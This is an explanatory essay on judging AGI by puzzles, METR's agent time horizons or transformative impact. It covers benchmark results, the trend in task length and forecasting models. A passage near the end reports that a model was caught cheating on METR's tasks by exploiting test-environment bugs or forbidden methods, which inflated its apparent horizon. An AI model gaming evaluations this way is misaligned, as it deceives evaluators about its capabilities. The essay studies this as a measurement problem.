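# Autonomy and task length as a way of deciding when AGI has arrived

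## Why judge AGI by long independent work rather than by puzzles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have never agreed on a stricter definition, so a claim that AGI has arrived depends heavily on the test used. In spring 2026, for example, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* noted that the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and the physicist who coined the term had both recently said AGI was already here. The article was mainly about a new set of puzzle games on which the best AI models at the time scored below 1%.

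Some people would test AI with puzzles that ordinary humans find easy. Others would look at how much work an AI agent can do alone. An agent is a model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or browser, until a task is done. Still others set abilities aside and look at how much AI changes the world, which is the idea of transformative AI.

### The puzzle test

The best-known puzzles are ARC-AGI, a set of tasks that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 with his paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". Chollet thought the field was wrong to measure skill at tasks, because skill depends on how much a system already knew and how much it practiced. ARC Prize, the foundation that he and Mike Knoop started to run the tests, says in its *ARC-AGI Series* that a developer with enough training data can "buy" skill. Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency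 in acquiring new skills, after allowing for prior knowledge, experience and how hard it is to generalize to the new tasks. On this view, an AGI is a system that learns as efficiently as a human does. ARC Prize rejects the rival definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, calling this a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence".

Learning efficiency is hard to observe directly, so the ARC Prize Foundation uses a rule of thumb and looks for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that when nobody can come up with any more of these tasks, "we will have achieved AGI".

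In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task shows a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The third version consists of small video games with no instructions. In tu93, a game mentioned in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must discover by trial and error that it is a sort of maze with guards and moving patrols. The games contain no words or cultural symbols and require only knowledge of things like object persistence and basic physics. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so pressing every key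 until something works earns a low score.

The best models of late 2026 have all but finished these puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for the leading models of November:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

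This happened fast. In March 2026 the frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In July GPT-5.6 got 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 got 30.2%, and on September 2 GPT-6 got 99.95%. ARC-AGI-2 had gone the same way a little earlier. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, had used that 3% as part of a case against AGI arriving very soon, and this part of the case has simply expired. For comparison, the average member of the human panel that ARC Prize recruited for ARC-AGI-2 scored 60%. (At least two people solved every task, which is the sense in which the set is easy for humans.)

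The ARC Prize foundation doesn't think AGI has arrived by Chollet's test. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, which ARC Prize accepts as surpassing human parity on its own measure of efficiency. The foundation called this meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. Astra scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, but only 62.7% when it had to rely on the notes it chose to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with only its own notes.

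That position is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the rule of thumb. A model can fail whenever somebody invents a new puzzle, but it can never quite pass, because nobody can survey all the puzzles people might still invent. The foundation acknowledges this, calling the gap between AI and humans "definitionally a moving target". It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Very few humans find either easy, so such a benchmark would no longer be the puzzle test that ARC Prize described in 2025.

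### The case for long work

If a model answered every question on a very hard exam correctly, an employer still wouldn't know whether to leave it alone with a project for a week. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, started from roughly this problem in its 2025 post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The best models of the time beat experts on most exam-style problems for a fraction of the cost, but they could not carry out substantial projects alone, or even reliably handle the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's explanation was that agents mostly had the skills for each step but failed when they had to string many steps together. Short questions don't measure that ability, however hard they are.

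METR therefore proposed measuring the length of tasks that agents can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, which is usually much shorter, as METR (2026) later explained.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the technical paper behind the post, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) object that benchmarks often consist of artificial tasks with no economic value, and that designers often pick tasks because current models fail at them. Picking tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" therefore makes AI look worse next to people than it is. The paper also considers danger. An AI that developed a biological weapon, or copied itself outside human control, would have to carry out a long series of actions and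 recover from its mistakes, and whether it could also solve a coloured-grid puzzle would make little difference to the harm.

Many competent payroll clerks would do badly on ARC-AGI-2, which doesn't matter to their employers. If an AI system can do a clerk's work from start to finish, the clerk's job is at risk even if the system has some odd weakness. This is a strong argument for anyone who cares about AGI because of how it would affect wages or safety.

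People who judge AGI by long independent work differ a lot in whether they will use the word AGI. The venture capital firm Sequoia uses it freely. Its essay *2026: This is AGI* declares that "Long-horizon agents are functionally AGI" and defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Its main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent searches job titles, finds them uninformative, tries conference talks and then social media, narrows the field to three people, rules out two and drafts an email to the third, all in 31 minutes. This is an illustration, not a documented case, and Sequoia concedes that agents still fail and can probably work reliably for only about 30 minutes, which is a low bar for AGI. Sequoia also says that its people are investors without the authority to propose a technical definition, and as a firm that invests in AI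 companies, it has something to gain when customers believe AGI is here.

OpenAI was more careful when it announced in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition includes task length, but it also includes human direction and a clear brief. In the post, OpenAI describes AGI as something it is working towards and never claims to have built it. People still set the research priorities and judge the results, and they often have to step in on the longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* described the intern as something like "a parallel execution layer around human researchers". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noticed how much OpenAI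 was now talking about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development, and remarked, "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison, 2026).

METR doesn't say that AGI has arrived either, so the investor is the only one who does. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI will manage month-long software tasks and say they can't rule out that such a system would transform society, but they distinguish this from general intelligence.

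### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet's side reasonably replies that success on long tasks in a heavily trained field may show skill gained from training rather than generality. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough background knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions very well, because the internet is full of code and software tests give a clear pass or fail. Building such checks for other fields is expensive, so companies do it where they expect a return. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that human reasoning isn't limited to such fields.

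METR's own findings fit the reply. Its tasks come mostly from software and research, and METR reported in January 2026 that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR also conceded that AI companies can train on anything a computer can grade. *METR Time Horizon 2.0*, a satirical post, applies METR's method to Microsoft Excel and finds a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks on a suite of 23 tasks. Excel is not AGI, so a system can have a long horizon on a narrow enough set of tasks without any generality.

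Developers can also raise puzzle scores by training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct ARC numbering for colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The foundation took this as a strong sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the results. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, by accident or on purpose, so it now keeps private test sets unlike anything public. That should make such training less effective, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to over 99% in about six weeks, and it's difficult to be sure that none of the gain came from training on games of the same kind. ARC Prize reads the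 jump as real progress in generalization.

One hypothetical system, the coder, can take a month-long software project from specification to finished product but cannot learn an unfamiliar card game. Another, the player, picks up any new game in minutes but cannot keep track of a project for more than an hour.

An employer would hire the coder and have no use for the player, and a government worried about cyberattacks should worry about the coder. Task length therefore ranks the two correctly by what they are about to do to the world. But the coder isn't AGI in the ordinary sense, because it does only one kind of intellectual work and couldn't retrain as a person could if that work disappeared. The player isn't AGI either, because it can handle only the first twenty minutes of a task and almost every job requires longer work.

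Whether the coder is plausible depends on how much it would have to learn during the month. In most real projects of that length, people have to learn things that nobody told them in advance, such as the quirks of an old codebase or what the client actually wants. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their milestone partly because new employees finish onboarding and start producing value at around that point, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context as a new hire does. It's hard to see how the coder could exist if the month is full of such learning, but it could easily exist if the work is a long chain of familiar pieces, in which case a one-month horizon would be weak evidence of generality.

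Some real AI agents resemble the player, though less extremely. R&D World presented Astra's puzzle results alongside a preprint in which AI agents worked as researchers for six days at a time, with budgets of $3,000. R&D World doesn't say that Astra was one of them. The agents were capable at reviewing literature, writing code and running experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' feedback. Their papers received reject and strong-reject scores.

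### How long is long enough

Anyone who uses task length to test for AGI must decide what length counts. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale rather than a single threshold. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. A 1-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI can sit exams and do most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. A 1-month AGI can found a startup, write a new operating system and become proficient in a new field. Ngo thinks a 1-year AGI would beat people at "basically everything", because longer projects can almost always be split into parts. That reasoning seems weak for mathematics, where working out how to split a problem is often the main difficulty. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs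 and close to being 1-minute AGIs.

The t-AGI standard is much more demanding than METR's horizon. A t-AGI has to beat most experts across most kinds of thinking, while an agent with a one-month horizon has to succeed half the time on software tasks. Kwa and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote.

Commenters on Ngo's post asked what the human is doing during the month. One had spent a month or two helping to design an unusual kind of lidar, a laser sensor, and had developed a set of connected concepts that weren't anywhere on the internet. This commenter thought summarising a 10,000-page book, which might also take a month, would be far easier for AI. Ngo answered that the scale already covers novel lidar research because it is a one-month task, and agreed that AI wouldn't become able to do all one-month tasks at once. Another commenter objected that people take more than a year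 to gain expertise in a field, and that an AI that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave humans with a place in the economy. This objection raises the same issue as the coder example and is close to Chollet's point about learning.

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues consider what horizon an AGI would have. An agent's X% horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to X%. Suppose an AGI can complete every task that expert humans can, however long, at least X% of the time. Its success rate never drops below X%, so its horizon is infinite. If that's right, no finite horizon marks the arrival of AGI, whether a month or a decade. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argues more bluntly that a one-month horizon isn't AGI because an AGI should be able to do any intellectual task a human can.

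Steady doubling can't reach an infinite horizon either, so if AGI arrives, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. This speed-up follows from assuming that AGI arrives, so it isn't evidence that AGI will arrive or a reason to expect it sooner. METR calls the argument for an infinite horizon a good one, but warns that there is little data on how quickly growth would accelerate. In one well-known forecasting model, changing that parameter alone could move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

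The LessWrong post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* disputes the premise, pointing out that long tasks tend to have many steps as well as hard ones. If each step carries a small chance ε of an irreversible mistake, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With one such mistake per 10,000 steps on average, the success rate falls below half after roughly 6,900 steps. Any real system would then have a finite time horizon, however clever it was. People make irreversible mistakes too, so an AI exactly as good as a human expert would also have a finite horizon.

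A more awkward problem is that very long tasks don't have a well-defined human time. METR estimates a task's length from the times of the people who succeed at it. This works for tasks of a few seconds, where 236 of 249 human attempts succeeded. On the longer software tasks only 286 of 558 did, though some of the failures had little to do with difficulty. For tasks of several years the method becomes unreliable. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, after many able mathematicians had tried and failed. It would be strange to conclude that a mathematician can prove such a theorem in seven years, when most would fail. An AI that succeeded at half of the tasks that took successful humans ten years might well be doing better than any human expert, and it would be odd to deny that it was AGI because its horizon was only ten years.

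There is probably some finite task length at which AI matches people, but nobody knows what it is, and it would vary with the tasks and the people. An alternative is to give humans and AI the same long tasks and see whose success rate falls faster as the tasks get longer. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* favours a human-relative measure and warns against treating METR's trends at a fixed success rate as a direct marker of progress towards human level. The obstacle is mostly practical, since somebody would have to pay many skilled people to attempt month-long tasks, knowing that many would fail.

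## How METR measures task length, and what the trend shows

METR paid skilled professionals to attempt tasks of up to about a day. In the method that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025, AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR uses the human times to measure the agents' performance. The first task suite, TH1 (Time Horizon 1), has 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplies 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench adds seven machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The third collection has 66 single steps of a developer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so that it could also measure models from before 2023.

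One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips.

### From human times to a horizon

METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, where an ordinary average would make it two and a half. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

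The contractors got the same instructions as the agents and knew nothing else about the project. A two-hour task is therefore two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the code might need much less. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on a few of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

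Each agent then attempts each task about eight times (six in METR's more recent evaluations), and every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that give a score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. In the notation of the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

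log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task in minutes, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means success falls off faster as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. The 50% time horizon is the t that solves this equation.

METR's January 2026 estimate of the task length at which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of success was 320 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.6, which makes α about 5. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by about 45%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which the model would reach on tasks of about 65 minutes, 2.3 doublings shorter than 320 minutes. A ten-hour task is 0.9 doublings longer than 320 minutes, and the model would have about a 37%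 chance of completing it.

Kwa and colleagues measured a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though the two grew at almost the same rate. Many employers would want 99% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Keeping an agent busy for a week doesn't give it a one-week horizon, because the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

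Near its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and had METR's fitted success probabilities. An agent that fails at a task will therefore often fail again on a second try.

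### The trend from 2019 to late 2026

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR later put the doubling time for the same period at 196 days; both figures are about seven months. But o3 was well above the line, and Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024.

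In January 2026, METR moved to a new task suite, TH1.1. METR dropped 15 tasks that had problems and added 73, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of these estimates in minutes, with confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
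| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimated task lengths fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes the trend line steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on TH1 and 131 days on TH1.1. For models since 2024, it is 109 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1. AI hadn't changed between the two calculations, so this difference came from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. On either suite, though, growth since 2024 is much faster than the seven-month trend, so the change of tasks can't explain all of the acceleration.

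*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, also found a speed-up on three of the metrics it examined. It attributes this to the metrics mostly covering programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may not have accelerated in the same way elsewhere.

By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. That month METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra explained that the interval was so wide because the suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model fails at so few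 tasks, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate drops to half. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next suite, TH2, on November 20, 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, which also warns that these capabilities are becoming more difficult to measure. TH2 includes tasks estimated to take people much longer. It also includes some open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these. The journalist Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed the main figures from the news site The Information: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the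 doubling time for task length is about 3.6 months.

That is about 110 days, between the 89 and 131 days from TH1.1. So the November update confirms the faster pace of recent years but gives no sign that growth has sped up again.

### How much the doubling time matters

Kwa and colleagues count one month of work as 167 hours, and in 2025 they expected AI to reach that milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. To reach 167 hours, the horizon has to grow about 31-fold, or almost exactly five doublings.

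| Doubling time | Years to a one-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 2.7 | summer 2028 |
| 131 days (TH1.1, since 2023) | 1.8 | September 2027 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 1.5 | May 2027 |
| 89 days (TH1.1, since 2024) | 1.2 | February 2027 |

Models have apparently just reached tasks the length of a 40-hour work week, which provides a useful check on these rates. Forty hours is 2.9 doublings from 320 minutes. If the task length doubled every 196 days, AI would have reached 40 hours in about June 2027. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the date would have been about October 2026. Unless the TH2 horizons are far too high, the seven-month figure is no longer a sensible basis for a forecast.

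Errors in the horizons themselves matter much less. If every horizon is half of what METR reports, the one-month date comes one doubling later, or 3.6 months at the current pace. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve, but using either end shifts the date by only about four months. METR is also more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks pushes all the models' horizons the same way.

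### How good the measurements are

The human times are less reliable for longer tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 TH1.1 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the whole suite rely on an expert's estimate because METR couldn't get valid human times. Faisal reported that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. The claim that AI can do a week of human work therefore depends heavily on someone's judgment that the work would take a week.

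METR's method also treats each human time as exact and ignores the people who failed. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted in late November. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because tasks are harder for people than the successful times suggest. If all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

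One remaining possible bias is that METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger contractors. Long tasks would then look shorter than if the contractors who did the short tasks had done them too, and true growth would be faster than METR's figure. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check this.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data, it was close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. With this correction, the curves predicted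 success on unseen tasks better, and the horizons of some older models moved outside METR's confidence intervals.

This weakens the figures that start in 2023, because GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes and its successors still had the flat part of the curve ahead of them. It doesn't explain the more recent pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat part when it came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, though it is based on only two models with wide intervals. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the curve might be flat or steep again for tasks beyond 30 hours, the range TH2 was meant to cover. If it's flat there, a small improvement in AI could appear as a jump in horizon from a week to a month.

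Cheating can distort a result even more. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids, and it normally marks such runs as failures. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. The 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and there was no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

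The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than 16 months of progress at the current doubling time, and there is no clearly right way to score the cheating that causes it. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust, so it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That seems sensible, but if people infer a model's abilities from the trend, they can't use that model to test the trend.

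Better tasks and stricter checks would help with most of this, but Cotra doubts that the time horizon still makes sense for work that takes several weeks. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A team can usually split up a month-long software project, though, as Ngo argued of long projects in general. Cotra suspects that many such projects are really "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, METR's rule about the thousand maths problems partly applies to them. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how many days a large team would need, instead of how long one person would take.

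If long projects split cleanly into smaller tasks, agents that can reliably handle 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some managing and others doing the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing six months of work so neatly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

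## Transformative AI: judging by effects on the world

Before joining METR, Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy cared less about whether a system counted as AGI than about when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It called such AI transformative.

### Karnofsky's definition

Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed one. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets most of the credit for such a change. It would also qualify if it could do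 the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for over half of world wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Finally, it would qualify if surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI became the main cause of such a change.

Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it used "transformative AI" to mean something much bigger than what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

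Karnofsky chose to judge AI by its effects rather than its abilities because he was deciding where to give money and wanted to know how many people AI would affect and how deeply. Knowing whether a machine is conscious doesn't answer that question. Cotra gave a similar reason in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021). People kept asking things like "what if it can't love?", she said, and the definition let Open Philanthropy set those debates aside.

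The definition can also include narrow systems. An AI that reads the scientific literature, comes up with hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up science enormously while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Even the hypothetical coder that can't learn a card game could be transformative if it writes better AI systems. Karnofsky thought this made transformative AI more likely to come soon, because there are many routes to it and most don't require copying everything a brain does. He put the chance at 10% or more within 20 years (by 2036).

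The definition still depends partly on abilities. The criterion about jobs concerns what AI could do and at what price, so a system could meet it even if every government banned its use. By contrast, nobody could apply the criterion about scientists until people agreed on which technology had caused the change, perhaps decades later. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither version of the definition strictly implies the other.

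### Cotra's biological anchors

Filan objected that a definition based only on impact doesn't describe what the AI would look like, and Cotra agreed that this was a drawback. To forecast transformative AI, she had to turn the definition back into something more concrete.

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) defines AI as "transformative" if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra thought a model that could do a remote worker's job, about as well and as cheaply, would be enough if companies ran many copies of it. She based her forecast on how much computation it would take to train a model roughly that capable, and when somebody could afford it. The report runs to over 200 pages, and she presented it as a draft that didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Epoch AI thought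 it had probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers.

Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra estimated it from biology. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put the brain's computing power at around 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's, so she guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times that computing power. From the way training computation grows with model size, she estimated that training it would take between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had taken about 10²³.

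Other "anchors" did not depend on the size of the model. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second for 30 years performs about 10²⁴ operations, which would be enough to train an AI that could learn as efficiently as a child. For the highest estimate, Cotra added up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, in case developers had to repeat evolution's search. The combined estimate covered about 22 orders of magnitude. She weighted the anchors by plausibility, which she called the most subjective part of the exercise, and compared the result with trends in chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms.

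The middle estimates cover such a wide range mainly because of what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is how long a model has to act during training before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after one word. A model learning the video game StarCraft might have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and one learning from hard maths problems might work for an hour before its answer is checked. If a model needs the same number of training episodes either way, hour-long episodes take 3,600 times as much computation as one-second episodes.

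METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a finished model can do, based on how long they take a person, while Cotra's measures how much experience a model needs for each lesson during training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word could still complete a task that takes a person a day. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's shortest horizon because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse the two measures, since success on short tasks doesn't show how much experience per lesson a transformative model would need.

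### What the forecast got wrong

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports that Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022.

One of her main reasons was that she had lowered the bar for what a model would need to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because much faster AI development would soon produce systems that could do the rest. By this standard, the first signs would appear inside a few AI companies, well before they were visible in economic growth figures.

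Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real improvement was about 200%. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this part, and she relied mainly on a paper about an old image-recognition task on which most of the easy gains were gone. Combined with some smaller errors, this led her to expect effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

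If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes almost 22 years to increase by a factor of a trillion, roughly the increase over GPT-3 that Cotra's model required. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes less than 12. A tenfold error in Cotra's estimate for the brain would therefore shift the answer by only a year or two, while a wrong growth rate moved it by a decade.

### Cotra's forecasts in 2026

By 2026 Cotra was using METR's time-horizon measure in her forecasts. In January she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent speed-up was real. In March, when METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". With ten months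 still to go, she didn't think agents would keep failing at half of all 24-hour tasks, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

METR's November update put recent models at about 40 hours. Her January median was clearly too low, but her March guess may have been too high. It's hard to be sure because she was guessing about tasks like those in the older suite.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

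On November 5, METR published a different sort of evidence, which bears more directly on the lower bar that Cotra set in 2022. For eleven weeks, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

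METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

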